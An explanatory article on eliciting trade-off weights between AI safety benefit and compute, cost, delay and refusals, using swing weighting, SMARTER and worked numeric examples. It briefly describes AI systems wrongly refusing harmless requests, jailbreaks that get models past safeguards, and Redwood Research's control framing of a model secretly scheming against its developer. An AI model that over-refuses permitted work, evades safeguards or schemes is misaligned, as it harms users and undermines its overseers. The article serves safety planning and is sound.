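# Eliciting Trade-off Weights Between AI Safety Benefit and Compute or Cost

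## What is a trade-off weight?

A trade-off weight is a number that records how much one improvement is worth to somebody compared with another, such as a lower chance of an accident compared with a lower bill. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose by explicitly modelling what those organisations want, put hypothetical choices to experts or managers and infer the weights from the answers. The theory took its standard form in Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, and analysts have since applied it to nuclear waste sites, energy policy and traffic plans. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes the aim as finding out how much somebody must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another.

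Before releasing a system, an AI developer can add a second model to screen every output, hire people to review suspicious accounts, or spend another month trying to break the system. Each of these safeguards should lower the probability of a serious incident, but each uses compute, money or time. The developer cannot look up how much a given drop in risk is worth. *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (2015) describes the same problem in defence planning, where no market sets a price for a unit of deterrence. A developer that skips the screening model has still decided, perhaps without writing down a figure, that the drop in risk was not worth the compute.

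Most of the evidence on how well people answer such questions comes from outside AI, mainly from nuclear waste siting, health and consumer choice, but the arithmetic is the same in every field.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer can release a model with no added safeguards (the baseline) or with a bundle of safeguards called Package P. Under the baseline, the yearly probability of a severe incident is 2.0%, with no added compute cost or delay. Package P lowers that probability to 1.4% but adds $30M in compute cost and delays the release by 4 weeks. These figures alone do not determine which option is better.

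Risk, cost and delay are the *attributes*, the measurable scales on which the developer compares its options. For each attribute, the analyst sets a worst and a best level, and the interval between them is the *range*.

| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Length of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a severe incident | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 percentage points |
| Added compute cost | $60M | $0 | $60M |
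| Release delay | 12 weeks | 0 weeks | 12 weeks |

A *swing* is the improvement of one attribute from the worst to the best end of its range. The swing on risk is a drop in yearly probability from 2.0% to 0.5%, and the swing on cost is a drop from $60M to $0.

Percentage points, dollars and weeks cannot be added together, so each attribute also needs a *value function*, which gives every level a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). All the value functions in the example are linear. A probability of 2.0% scores 0, 0.5% scores 1, and the midpoint, 1.25%, scores 0.5. Linearity means that each tenth of a percentage point of risk changes the score by the same amount anywhere in the range, and the same is true of each million dollars and each week.

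### The additive model

The usual way to combine the scores is to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, write this *additive model* as

v(x) = Σ w_i v_i(x_i), with Σ w_i = 1

where x is an option, x_i its level on attribute i, v_i the value function for that attribute and w_i the weight. In the example the sum has three terms, one each for risk, cost and delay.

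Under the formula, an option with every attribute at its worst level scores 0 on each, so its total is 0. Improving only its risk, from 2.0% to 0.5%, raises the safety score from 0 to 1 and the total by w_S, the weight on safety. A weight is therefore the share of total value that comes from one attribute's swing from its worst level to its best. The weight w_S is meaningful only for the change from 2.0% to 0.5%, not for safety in general.

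*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on managing an invasive species, acknowledges that the additive model is a simplification that rules out many preferences a person might hold. It uses the model anyway because only the weights then have to be elicited. With n attributes, that means n − 1 numbers, since the weights have a fixed sum. Two elicitation procedures are common. In swing weighting, the expert ranks and rates the swings. In the direct trade-off method, the expert adjusts one attribute until two hypothetical options are equally good.

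Adding scores also lets a good score on one attribute make up for a bad score on another. Somebody who thinks that no saving could justify a yearly risk above 3% cannot express that with a weight. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for public-sector decisions, suggests a partial remedy of setting an absolute minimum on each attribute and removing the options that miss it before adding any scores.

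### When the sum is allowed

The additive model requires *mutual preferential independence*, which means that the trade-off a person makes between any two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others.

A weighted-sum model fails when the acceptable trade-off between two criteria depends on a third. Suppose the head of product at the developer would accept $20M of extra cost to reduce risk by half a point if the release is on time. If the release slips by 12 weeks, the company loses a quarter's revenue and runs short of cash, and she would then accept only $8M for the same reduction. Both answers are reasonable, but no single set of weights can reproduce both. When two options have the same delay, the delay term cancels out of the comparison, so the model gives the same answer at 12 weeks as at zero.

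*Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) states that, for three or more attributes, an additive value function can represent a person's ranking of options if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. With two attributes, the theorem needs a further condition. When money is one of the attributes, this independence means that the amount a person would pay to improve one attribute cannot depend on the levels of the others. The head of product's answers violate this requirement because the amount she would pay to reduce risk changes with the delay. Her answers do satisfy a much weaker condition that is easy to mistake for independence, since she prefers less risk to more at any delay.

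Attributes can also be preferentially independent when they are correlated in the world. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's handbook on appraising public spending, recommends choosing criteria with no causal relationship between them. That may help to avoid counting the same effect twice, but the additive model does not require it. For example, a larger screening model catches more misuse because it uses more compute, but a person can still keep the same trade-off between risk and cost.

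According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical sign of failure is that people become reluctant to answer and say "it depends", meaning that it depends on some other attribute. It recommends redefining the attributes, which is usually simpler than moving to a more complicated formula. The head of product's difficulty came from lost revenue. If the analyst counts that revenue in dollars together with the compute bill, her answers may well satisfy the condition, because a curved value function for money can represent each further million hurting more. Pöyhönen (1998) remarks in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* that the condition often fails and that most analysts never test it.

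Even where preferential independence holds, it guarantees only a sum that puts the options in the right order. It does not by itself guarantee that the gaps between totals measure how strongly the person prefers one option to another. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2022) disagree about whether to call an earlier study's value function "measurable", the technical word for one whose gaps do carry that meaning. Dyer wanted to use the term, but Smith objected that the study's own team had never claimed the function was measurable. The distinction matters to anyone who rates swings, because a rating of "half as valuable" describes strength of preference, not order. Even with a measurable value function, a total of 0.8 is not twice as good as 0.4, because only the gaps carry meaning and zero is just the point where every range happens to end.

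### From weights to an exchange rate

A weight on its own is hard to dispute because it has no units. The *exchange rate* is the cost a person would accept for one unit of safety, measured here in dollars per percentage-point reduction in yearly risk. If the value functions are linear, it can be calculated from the weights in a few steps.

Write R_S for the length of the risk range and R_C for the length of the cost range. Lowering the risk by Δs points raises the safety score by Δs / R_S, and so raises the total by w_S × Δs / R_S. Spending a further Δc lowers the total by w_C × Δc / R_C. The most that the person would pay is the Δc at which the gain and the loss are equal:

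w_S × Δs / R_S = w_C × Δc / R_C

Dividing through gives the exchange rate:

Δc / Δs = (w_S / R_S) / (w_C / R_C)

The top of the fraction is the value of one percentage point and the bottom is the value of one dollar. Delay has dropped out, as preferential independence says it must. (With curved value functions the rate would differ from one part of the range to another.)

In the example, R_S is 1.5 percentage points and R_C is $60M. Someone who gives the two swings equal weight has an exchange rate of $60M / 1.5, or $40M per percentage point. If she gives the risk swing twice the weight of the cost swing, the rate is $80M per percentage point.

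Suppose a company announces that safety has a weight of 0.5 in its release decisions. For simplicity, assume cost is the only other attribute, so its weight is also 0.5. The announcement is consistent with any of the following.

| Range for yearly risk | Range for added cost | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 0.5% | $60M to $0 | $40M per point |
| 2.0% to 1.9% | $60M to $0 | $600M per point |
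| 2.0% to 0.5% | $6M to $0 | $4M per point |

The highest rate is 150 times the lowest, but the weight is 0.5 in all three rows, so the weight alone doesn't show whether the company would spend heavily on safety or hardly at all. Similarly, a person whose exchange rate stays the same has to give a different weight when the range changes. Even the safety weight and the ranges together don't determine the exchange rate once delay is back in the model, because cost and delay share the remaining 0.5. With the example's ranges, a cost weight of 0.4 gives $50M per point, and a cost weight of 0.1 gives $200M.

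People nonetheless give weights without any range in mind, usually because somebody has asked them how important each attribute is. These are called *importance weights*. Pöyhönen illustrates the problem with a job seeker who says salary is her most important goal, but who would turn down a job that paid 10 Finnish marks more and was worse in every other way. The treasury supplement gives the example of a family buying a car. Asked in the abstract, the family would put a high weight on safety. But if all the cars on their list score about the same for safety, that weight should be low, because safety hardly helps them choose. Staff at an AI developer would probably agree just as readily that safety comes first. If every package under consideration left the risk between 1.9% and 2.0%, however, their agreement would be a poor reason to buy the most expensive one.

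Some analysts would leave cost out of the weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function tells civil servants to weight only the benefits, estimate costs in a separate analysis, and then compare the two. It does this to protect the cost estimates and to stay consistent with cost-benefit analysis, which British government rules require for the final shortlist unless officials use cost-effectiveness analysis instead. A developer who did the same would have a benefit score and a dollar cost for each package. That would be enough to reject a package that costs more and achieves less than another, but not to choose between a cheap package with a modest benefit and an expensive one with a larger benefit. Anyone who makes that choice applies an unstated exchange rate between benefit and cost, which eliciting weights is meant to make explicit.

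### What a safeguard does and what that is worth

The 1.4% in the example is a factual estimate of what Package P does, and tests or later events could show it to be wrong. No test result could refute the exchange rate, because it is a value judgement about what a reduction in risk is worth.

Analysts ask for the expected risk reduction and the value of each point separately because people can agree on a price while disagreeing about both. Suppose one engineer believes that a new classifier removes 0.4 points of risk and values each point at $25M. Her colleague believes that it removes 0.2 points and values each point at $50M. Each would pay up to $10M, so they would seem to agree if they discussed only the price. If a trial then showed that the classifier removes 0.4 points, the first engineer would still pay up to $10M, but the second would pay up to $20M.

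The Government Analysis Function's guide assigns performance figures and weights to different roles. Subject matter experts gather evidence on how each option performs, and should not express preferences while doing so. "Decision stakeholders" supply the weights, and analysts should not rely on them for the performance figures. One person may hold both roles, provided she knows which one she is speaking in. The guide also advises caution about letting people score options directly from 0 to 100, because such a score mixes an option's performance with how much the rater likes it. If an engineer gives a package 70 out of 100 for safety, the score combines an estimate with a value judgement, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

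Technical experts earn authority on estimates through feedback. A security engineer has watched classifiers fail, knows which attacks get through, and can compare her forecasts with what happened. She does not learn from this how much of her employer's money, or how many weeks of her customers' waiting, reducing risk by a point is worth. The money is not hers, and many of the people an incident would hurt do not work for the developer. Her view of the exchange rate may be a good one, but her skill with classifiers does not give it priority over the views of everybody else affected. For government decisions, the UK guidance has an answer to whose values count: spending should serve social welfare, and the people who set the weights should be able to see the whole problem. That answer does not automatically apply to a private company, where directors, customers and bystanders may want different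 things.

One argument for asking experts is that someone who has no idea what a severe incident would involve can hardly put a sensible value on avoiding one, and the engineers often understand such incidents best. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* took its value judgements from a single expert. That is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but the resulting weights are the expert's own preferences, and people who have to live with the species in the study might have different ones.

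Values can also affect the estimates. An engineer who has to name one figure must decide how much evidence she needs before she counts a safeguard as working, and she will require more if she dreads incidents. Her 1.4% may then already include a safety margin. If the weights also reflect that dread, the model counts it twice. An analyst can reduce the problem by asking her for a best estimate with an interval and leaving the caution to whoever supplies the weights.

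## How are safety and cost turned into scales?

The developer in the example measures safety by the yearly probability of a severe incident, which nobody can observe directly. Its engineers can more easily measure something like the share of test attacks that get through. Decision analysts would call that share a *proxy attribute*, an indirect measure that they expect to move with the objective. A *natural attribute* measures the objective itself in a unit already in general use, such as dollars for cost or deaths for accidents. Where no such unit exists, analysts build a *constructed attribute*, usually by describing each level of the scale.

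Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a constructed scale for *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker more than existing tools do, works on more kinds of tasks, takes less effort to turn into an attack, and is easier to find. The first two criteria concern what the attacker gains, and the last two concern how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem. Anyone who combines the four into one severity score therefore makes a trade-off between the attacker's gain and speed before any expert weighs safety against cost.

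### What an expert assumes about a safety scale

The *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that succeed, is easy to measure and repeat. But to say what a lower rate is worth, an expert must make assumptions about how many people will attempt serious misuse, how often they will retry, whether the test attacks resemble theirs, and how often a successful attack leads to harm.

The size of a safety benefit can depend on how many times an attacker is assumed to try. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers, smaller models that screen what users send and what the main model writes. In a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. For an attacker who tries once, that is a 95% reduction. For one who makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is still 1 − (1 − 0.044)^50, or about 89%. Real attempts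 are not independent, so this figure is not a forecast. But two engineers could value the same drop very differently if they assume different numbers of attempts.

The yearly probability of a severe incident avoids most of these assumptions, because anyone who calculates it must estimate attempts and retries explicitly. But it still treats all severe incidents alike. Suppose the 2.0% baseline consists of a 1.9% chance of an incident that harms 100 people and a 0.1% chance of one that harms 10,000. A safeguard that cuts the chance of the smaller incident by 0.6 percentage points prevents 0.6 expected casualties a year, while one that cuts the chance of the larger incident by only 0.06 points prevents 6.

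*Expected harm*, the sum of each incident's probability times its damage, would rank those two safeguards correctly for somebody who cares only about the average number of casualties. Calculating it requires a probability for every size of incident, and the largest incidents have the least data. It also gives a 0.1% chance of 10,000 casualties the same score as 10 certain casualties, so representing the preferences of a person who dreads catastrophes would require a curved value function.

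### The bias towards proxies

Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, tested whether people can make the inferences needed to value a proxy. Keeney and Raiffa had suspected that they could not. Each participant judged pollution-control outcomes twice, once described by control cost and the amount of pollution-related illness, and once by control cost and the level of emissions. Emissions mattered only as an indirect measure of illness, so the value a participant placed on avoiding illness and the uncertain link from emissions to illness determined how much a cut in emissions should have been worth to that participant.

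Nearly all participants gave emissions too much weight by this standard. The bias was large and led to substantially worse choices in a simulated policy decision. Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations. The data strongly favoured the explanation that people applied a general attitude about how much health matters relative to money to whichever health-related scale they were shown. The other two explanations were that people replaced each emissions level with their best guess of the illness it causes, or with the worst case.

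If an AI expert did the same, the error could be large. Suppose she gives the risk swing twice the weight of the $60M cost swing, which values each percentage point of yearly risk at $80M. The analyst then replaces yearly risk with attack success rate, on a range from 40% to 10%. She believes the full improvement would lower yearly risk by only 0.4 points, so it should be worth $32M to her, about half the cost swing. If she keeps the ratio at two to one because she thinks safety matters twice as much as money, she now values each point of risk at $300M.

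The 1987 participants were judging pollution. An engineer who works with classifiers every day may judge the link between tests and incidents better than those participants judged emissions. To avoid relying on this, the analyst can ask for weights on incident risk and have somebody separately estimate how test results translate into that risk.

### Scales for cost

*Compute overhead* is the extra computation a safety measure needs, as a share of what the system would use without it. To weight it, an expert has to know what the computation costs. If the developer in the example spends $200M a year running its model, Package P's $30M is an overhead of 15%. The same classifier has a lower percentage overhead when the model it protects is more expensive to run.

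Dollars are a natural attribute for most of the costs, though they leave out what the developer could have done with scarce chips. Delay is partly a proxy for lost sales and partly a burden on customers who have to wait.

Wrongly refused requests are harder to put on a scale because the harm to users varies so much. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards, a fault that Anthropic fixed within days. A student can find that answer elsewhere, but a blocked drug researcher may lose a day's work. Fable 5 also passes many blocked requests to a less capable model, which usually harms the user less than an outright refusal. A simple count of blocked requests ignores both differences.

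Developers trade these burdens against one another even when they give up no safety. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company accepted more wrongly blocked requests to avoid that delay.

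### What a real safeguard costs

Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures, for its classifiers. The version described in February 2025 raised compute costs by 23.7%. By January 2026, a new version added roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. With a $200M compute bill, the added cost would fall from about $47M to $2M, and the score on the example's cost range would rise from 0.21 to 0.97.

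*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four successive systems. Paid testers tried to get past each one, and the team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as detailed if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Classifier compute (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Share of production traffic refused |
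|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request that prompted it, which made it more robust but required 50% more compute. The cascade sends everything through a small classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the production-grade system, a *probe* does the first screening. It is a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced, so it adds almost no compute.

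The 3.5 in the compute column is a percentage of the compute the last generation added, not of the main model's compute. If the last generation added about 23.7% to the main model's compute, the new system adds about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of 1%.

The savings in compute are far better established than the differences in robustness. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries gives a standard 95% interval of almost zero to 0.028 per thousand for the true rate, and the upper end is higher than the rate observed for the last generation. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the testers' rewards over time. An expert asked to weight the range from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand should know that the 0.005 figure is based on a single vulnerability.

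The improvement in refusals depends on the starting point. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. The fall is about a third if measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for their own version of the earlier system. The figures for production traffic also count all refusals, including correct ones.

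Refusals have since gone both up and down. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. (A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05%.) Anthropic had deliberately made the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, wider than in any earlier launch. In August it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* similarly complains that any capability score measured with the classifiers on can change, because Anthropic can retune them whenever it likes. A cost range based on last year's safeguards may likewise include options that no longer exist.

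### Confining the cost to a few tasks

A common objection to expensive safeguards is that a developer who pays for them will lose customers to one who does not. The objection is strongest if the developer applies the safeguard to every task. If it treats only a fraction f of its tasks, at m times the normal cost, and spends a share s of its normal compute on deciding which ones to treat, the total overhead is

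s + f × (m − 1)

A safeguard that makes a task 100 times as expensive, perhaps because several models check each step, would add $19.8B to a $200M bill if applied to every task. Applied to one task in a thousand, it would add $19.8M, or 9.9%, plus the cost of screening, assuming the selected tasks are of average size. The result is sensitive to f, the fraction of tasks treated, since treating one task in a hundred would roughly double the bill.

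Anthropic's cascades work this way. In the production-grade system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive classifier. But confining the safeguard also limits its benefit. If the screen recognises only 80% of the dangerous tasks, the expensive safeguard is never applied to the other 20%. The analyst therefore has to lower the estimates of both risk removed and cost. The loss of benefit may be small where dangerous tasks are easy to recognise or isolate, as with access to a company's bank account.

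### Safety and usefulness

Some AI safety researchers weigh safety against a single quantity called usefulness instead of against each burden separately. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, lists several ways to define safety and usefulness.

One definition puts safety and usefulness on the same scale. Safety is the probability that the developer's own AI does not cause a catastrophe by acting against the developer's intentions, and usefulness is the probability that nobody else causes one. A developer might use this definition if it believes that falling behind a reckless competitor is dangerous. Someone who thinks all catastrophes are equally bad would then trade about one percentage point of safety for one of usefulness, at least while both risks are small. Most of the disagreement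 would therefore be about the estimates of these probabilities.

Another definition measures usefulness as the developer's rate of progress towards its goals, relative to its rate if it ignored the risk from its own AI. On this scale, a safeguard's burden might equal a 20% slowdown of all the developer's resources, including both labour and compute. This includes burdens that a compute bill leaves out, such as the time engineers spend waiting for approvals. But Redwood Research points out that anyone who uses this scale needs a full model of how speed affects risk. Because the slowdown is a proxy, an expert who weights it has to supply that model herself, just as Fischer's participants had to link emissions to illness.

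A model is *scheming* if it secretly works towards goals its developer did not intend. In its work on control, Redwood Research defines safety as how well things go if the model is scheming, and usefulness as how well they go if it is not. As an approximation, it measures safety by the probability of catastrophe given scheming. Suppose a safeguard lowers that probability from 30% to 10%. If scheming is certain, the safeguard reduces the risk of catastrophe from scheming by 20 percentage points, but if the chance of scheming is 5%, it reduces that risk by only 1 point. If an expert weights the 20-point drop without stating her probability of scheming, her weight combines that probability with how much she values safety.

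Redwood Research also considers outsiders who disagree with the developer and want to influence it. In this case, usefulness is whatever the developer's decisions aim at, and safety is whatever the outsider values. The exchange rate then describes how much one party will concede to the other, and two outsiders with different fears would be measuring different things as "safety".

### Counting a burden twice

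If the measure of slowdown already includes compute, compute overhead should not be a separate attribute. Otherwise, the model counts the same burden twice and gives safety less weight.

In the invented example, suppose that the swings on safety, compute cost and delay deserve weights in the ratio 100:40:40, and that delay matters only because it loses revenue. The analyst then adds lost revenue as a fourth attribute and asks the expert about it separately. The expert gives it 40 too, because it is the same burden as delay.

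| | Delay counted once | Delay counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on safety | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Weight on compute cost | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Weight on delay and lost revenue together | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Total value of the baseline | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Total value of Package P | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Package P wins when delay counts once and loses when it counts twice, although neither the facts nor the expert's values have changed.

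Overlaps between attributes can be hard to see. Anthropic charges Fable 5 customers for some blocked requests, including those that a classifier stops partway through an answer. A customer who compares models on both the total bill and the number of blocked requests therefore counts those charges twice. To avoid this, the customer can ask how much each attribute would matter if the other were held fixed. Losing an answer would be unwelcome even with a full refund, so blocked requests can stay on the list, but their weight should cover only the lost answer.

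### Splitting an attribute

Weights can shift even when attributes don't overlap. If an analyst splits the attribute "total burden" into compute, delay and refusals, the three new weights should add up to the old one. In experiments they tended to add up to more, an effect decision analysts call *splitting bias*. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported it in 1988 in one of the first studies, and others found similar effects around the same time. Pöyhönen notes that the participants in all these experiments were students and that the conclusions rested mainly on weights averaged over large groups.

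Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen objected that an average can show a bias that many of the people in it do not have. In one of their illustrations, the average weight of an objective with four parts was about 0.5 when people weighted it as a whole, but 0.64 when the weights of its parts were added up. One person in that average gave nearly equal weights, 0.77 and 0.79.

The objection left open whether individuals were biased at all. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen then ran an experiment with Hans Vrolijk and found that they were. Dividing an attribute sometimes raised its total weight and sometimes lowered it, depending on the person and on how the attributes were arranged. They traced much of this to the numbers people like to use. For example, someone might rate safety at 100 and total burden at 70, which gives burden a weight of 0.41. If asked to rate three separate burdens instead, the same person might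 write 70, 60 and 50 because these are convenient numbers in the right order, which raises the combined weight to 0.64.

Some methods build the effect in. SMARTER asks only for a ranking of the swings and fills in the weights with a formula. For the attribute ranked k-th out of n, the weight is

w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

When a person ranks safety above a single cost attribute, safety gets a weight of 0.75 and cost gets 0.25. If the analyst splits cost into three attributes and the person still ranks safety first, safety's weight falls to 0.52 and the three costs together get 0.48. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed that this happens even when the person's judgements are completely consistent.

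An AI developer's list is likely to have more entries for costs than for safety, because compute, delay and refusals are easy to name separately while safety often appears as one line. Splitting safety into biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control could shift the weights toward safety instead. An analyst can check for this by asking an expert to weight an objective both as a whole and in parts, then showing the expert any gap between the two. Pöyhönen found no reports of such biases from real applications, but she attributes this to analysts not checking for them.

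### Should cost be inside the sum?

Analysts disagree about whether cost should be one of the weighted attributes. The Government Analysis Function advises weighting only the benefits, which leaves cost out of the weighted sum. Pöyhönen describes a traffic-planning exercise in the Helsinki area that included cost. It placed travellers' costs under personal service, and investment and maintenance costs under socio-economic effects, alongside a separate item for how the investment would be financed.

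If cost is kept separate from the safety scale, an analyst can plot the four classifier systems with compute on one axis and the observed vulnerability rate on the other. The production-grade system uses less compute and has a lower vulnerability rate than the other three, so an analyst can choose it without an exchange rate between compute and safety. Such a plot could not have settled the choice when the exchange classifier was new, because that system halved the last generation's observed vulnerability rate but used 50% more compute.

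Refusals are a burden separate from monetary cost. The production-grade system refused 0.050% of traffic and the cascade refused 0.036%, so choosing the production-grade system, which is cheaper, means about 14 more refusals per 100,000 requests. A plot with one cost axis can include refusals only if someone converts them into dollars or subtracts them from the benefit, and either step needs a trade-off weight. Keeping money on its own axis therefore doesn't remove the need to weight other burdens.

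Falling prices are a better reason to keep cost out of the weighted sum. Suppose the most expensive option drops from $47M to $2M and the analyst shortens the cost range to match. If cost is in the sum, its weight has to change, and so do all the others, because the weights add up to 1. Leaving cost out keeps the relative weights among the benefits unchanged. A developer that does include cost can protect itself by recording the exchange rate alongside the weights.

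## How does swing weighting work?

Swing weighting grew out of SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, which the psychologist Ward Edwards published in 1977. In SMART, the expert ranks the attributes by importance and gives the least important one 10 points. She then works up the ranking, giving each attribute a higher score according to its relative importance, and the analyst divides each score by the total to get the weights. If she gave delay 10 points, compute cost 20 and safety 80, their weights would be 0.09, 0.18 and 0.73.

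These are importance weights. Nobody has told her the ranges, so her 80 points for safety don't depend on how far the packages could lower the risk. Pape (2020), in *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, also points out that people read importance scales differently, since a 5 out of 10 has no fixed meaning until somebody defines it.

In a 1986 textbook, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Edwards described a method that takes the attributes' ranges into account. The expert rates swings instead of attributes, starting from the most valued swing instead of the least important attribute. In 1994 Edwards and Hutton Barron added swing weights to SMART and called the result SMARTS, with the last S standing for swings. They also proposed SMARTER, in which the expert only ranks the swings.

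### The questions

For the invented example, an analyst could read out the following.

1. "Imagine a release with a 2.0% yearly chance of a severe incident, $60M of added compute cost and a 12-week delay. You can move one of these to its best level, which is a 0.5% chance, no added cost or no delay. The other two stay as they are. Which would you improve first?"
2. Suppose she picks the risk. "We'll give that improvement, from 2.0% to 0.5%, a value of 100 points. An improvement that was worth nothing to you would get 0."
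3. "Go back to the release we started with. This time you can only cut the compute cost, from $60M to nothing. How many points is that worth, compared with the 100?" The analyst then asks the same about cutting the delay from 12 weeks to none.
4. "You gave the cost improvement 50 points. Is it worth half as much to you as the risk improvement, or did you only mean that it comes second?"
5. The analyst adds up the points and divides each score by the total.

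The fourth question is easy to skip, but the weights depend on it. Someone who writes 100, 90 and 80 may only mean to rank three swings, but the resulting weights will count the last swing as four-fifths as valuable as the first.

As another check, Pape suggests comparing the top swing with two smaller ones combined. If the expert gives cost and delay 50 points each, she should be indifferent between improving the risk alone and improving both of the others. If she would much rather have the lower risk, at least one of the 50s is too high. Because the value functions are linear, half of the risk swing should be worth as much as the whole cost swing, so a third check is to ask the expert whether she would pay $60M to lower the yearly risk from 2.0% to 1.25%.

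Comparing every swing with a single favourite becomes tiring when the list is long. Pape's project had 55 personnel decisions to weight, such as whom to promote. Participants weighted broad areas of work against each other, then the processes within each area, then the decisions within each process, and Pape multiplied the three weights. The weighting took about 65 minutes on average for those who did all of it. Of the 24 professionals in the project, only 8 weighted the individual decisions.

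Pape combined the participants' answers by taking the geometric mean of each weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A geometric mean is zero whenever any of its terms is zero, so if a developer used this method, one engineer who gave a safety swing no points would set that swing's group weight to zero.

### The example worked through

Suppose the expert gives the risk swing 100 points and the other two 50 each. The total is 200, so the weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.25 for compute cost and 0.25 for delay. With the ranges from the example, the exchange rate is

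(0.5 / 1.5) / (0.25 / 60) = 80

or $80M per percentage point of yearly risk. The same calculation for delay gives $5M per week.

Package P lowers risk and raises cost and delay, each by only part of its range, so each swing counts in proportion to that part.

| Change from the baseline to Package P | Share of the range | Points for the full swing | Points gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk falls from 2.0% to 1.4% | 40% | 100 | +40 |
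| Compute cost rises from $0 to $30M | 50% | 50 | −25 |
| Delay rises from 0 to 4 weeks | 33% | 50 | −16.7 |
| Total | | | −1.7 |

Package P therefore falls 1.7 points below the baseline, out of a possible 200. In dollars, the expert values the 0.6-point drop in risk at $48M, which is $2M less than the package's cost of $30M in compute and $20M in delay.

Her answers are not nearly precise enough to support that margin. If she had given cost and delay 48 points each, the two options would have tied, and at 47 each Package P would have won, but few people would think to give a number as specific as 47. The analyst should read the implied figures back to her ("you would pay up to $80M to remove a percentage point, and $5M to release a week earlier"), because she may find it easier to object to a price than to a weight of 0.25.

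### Ranking the swings without rating them

SMARTER requires no ratings from the expert. With three swings, the formula from the discussion of splitting bias always gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, regardless of the expert or the swings.

Decision analysts call these *rank-order centroid* weights, because they lie at the centre of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. If the ranking is safety, cost, delay, the three extreme sets are all the weight on safety, half each on safety and cost, and equal weight on all three. Averaging these sets gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

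The expert in the example valued cost and delay equally, so she has to break the tie arbitrarily. If she ranks cost second, the exchange rates are $88M per percentage point and $2M per week. If she ranks delay second, they are $220M and $12.5M, which makes the price of safety two and a half times as high.

Package P also wins either way, by 0.07 or 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1, although her ratings put it slightly behind. Her ranking doesn't support such a clear result. With cost second, the ranking is consistent with giving safety all the weight, which puts Package P 0.40 ahead of the baseline, and with giving all three weights the same value, which puts it 0.14 behind. When one option wins at all the extremes the ranking allows, the ranking is enough. Otherwise, the result depends on a strength of preference that is built into the formula and that the expert never expressed.

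### Anchoring on the first number

People who estimate a quantity tend to stay too close to the first number they see, a bias called *anchoring*. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation of SMART, Swing, and best-worst* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune before asking people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who got 10 on the wheel answered 25% on average, and those who got 65 answered 45%.

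SMART starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points, while swing weighting starts by giving the most valued swing 100. People who stay too close to the starting number give major attributes too few points in SMART and minor swings too many in swing weighting. Both errors make the weights too similar, so minor attributes count for too much.

To show that a weight is too high, a researcher needs a correct weight to compare it with. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, therefore gave university students an estimation problem with a known answer, based on information in graphical form. The students used both SMART and swing weighting, and with each method they showed the expected bias, overestimating the small items and underestimating the large ones. The two methods differed only slightly, with SMART weights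 about 0.022 lower than swing weights for the smallest item and about 0.024 higher for the largest.

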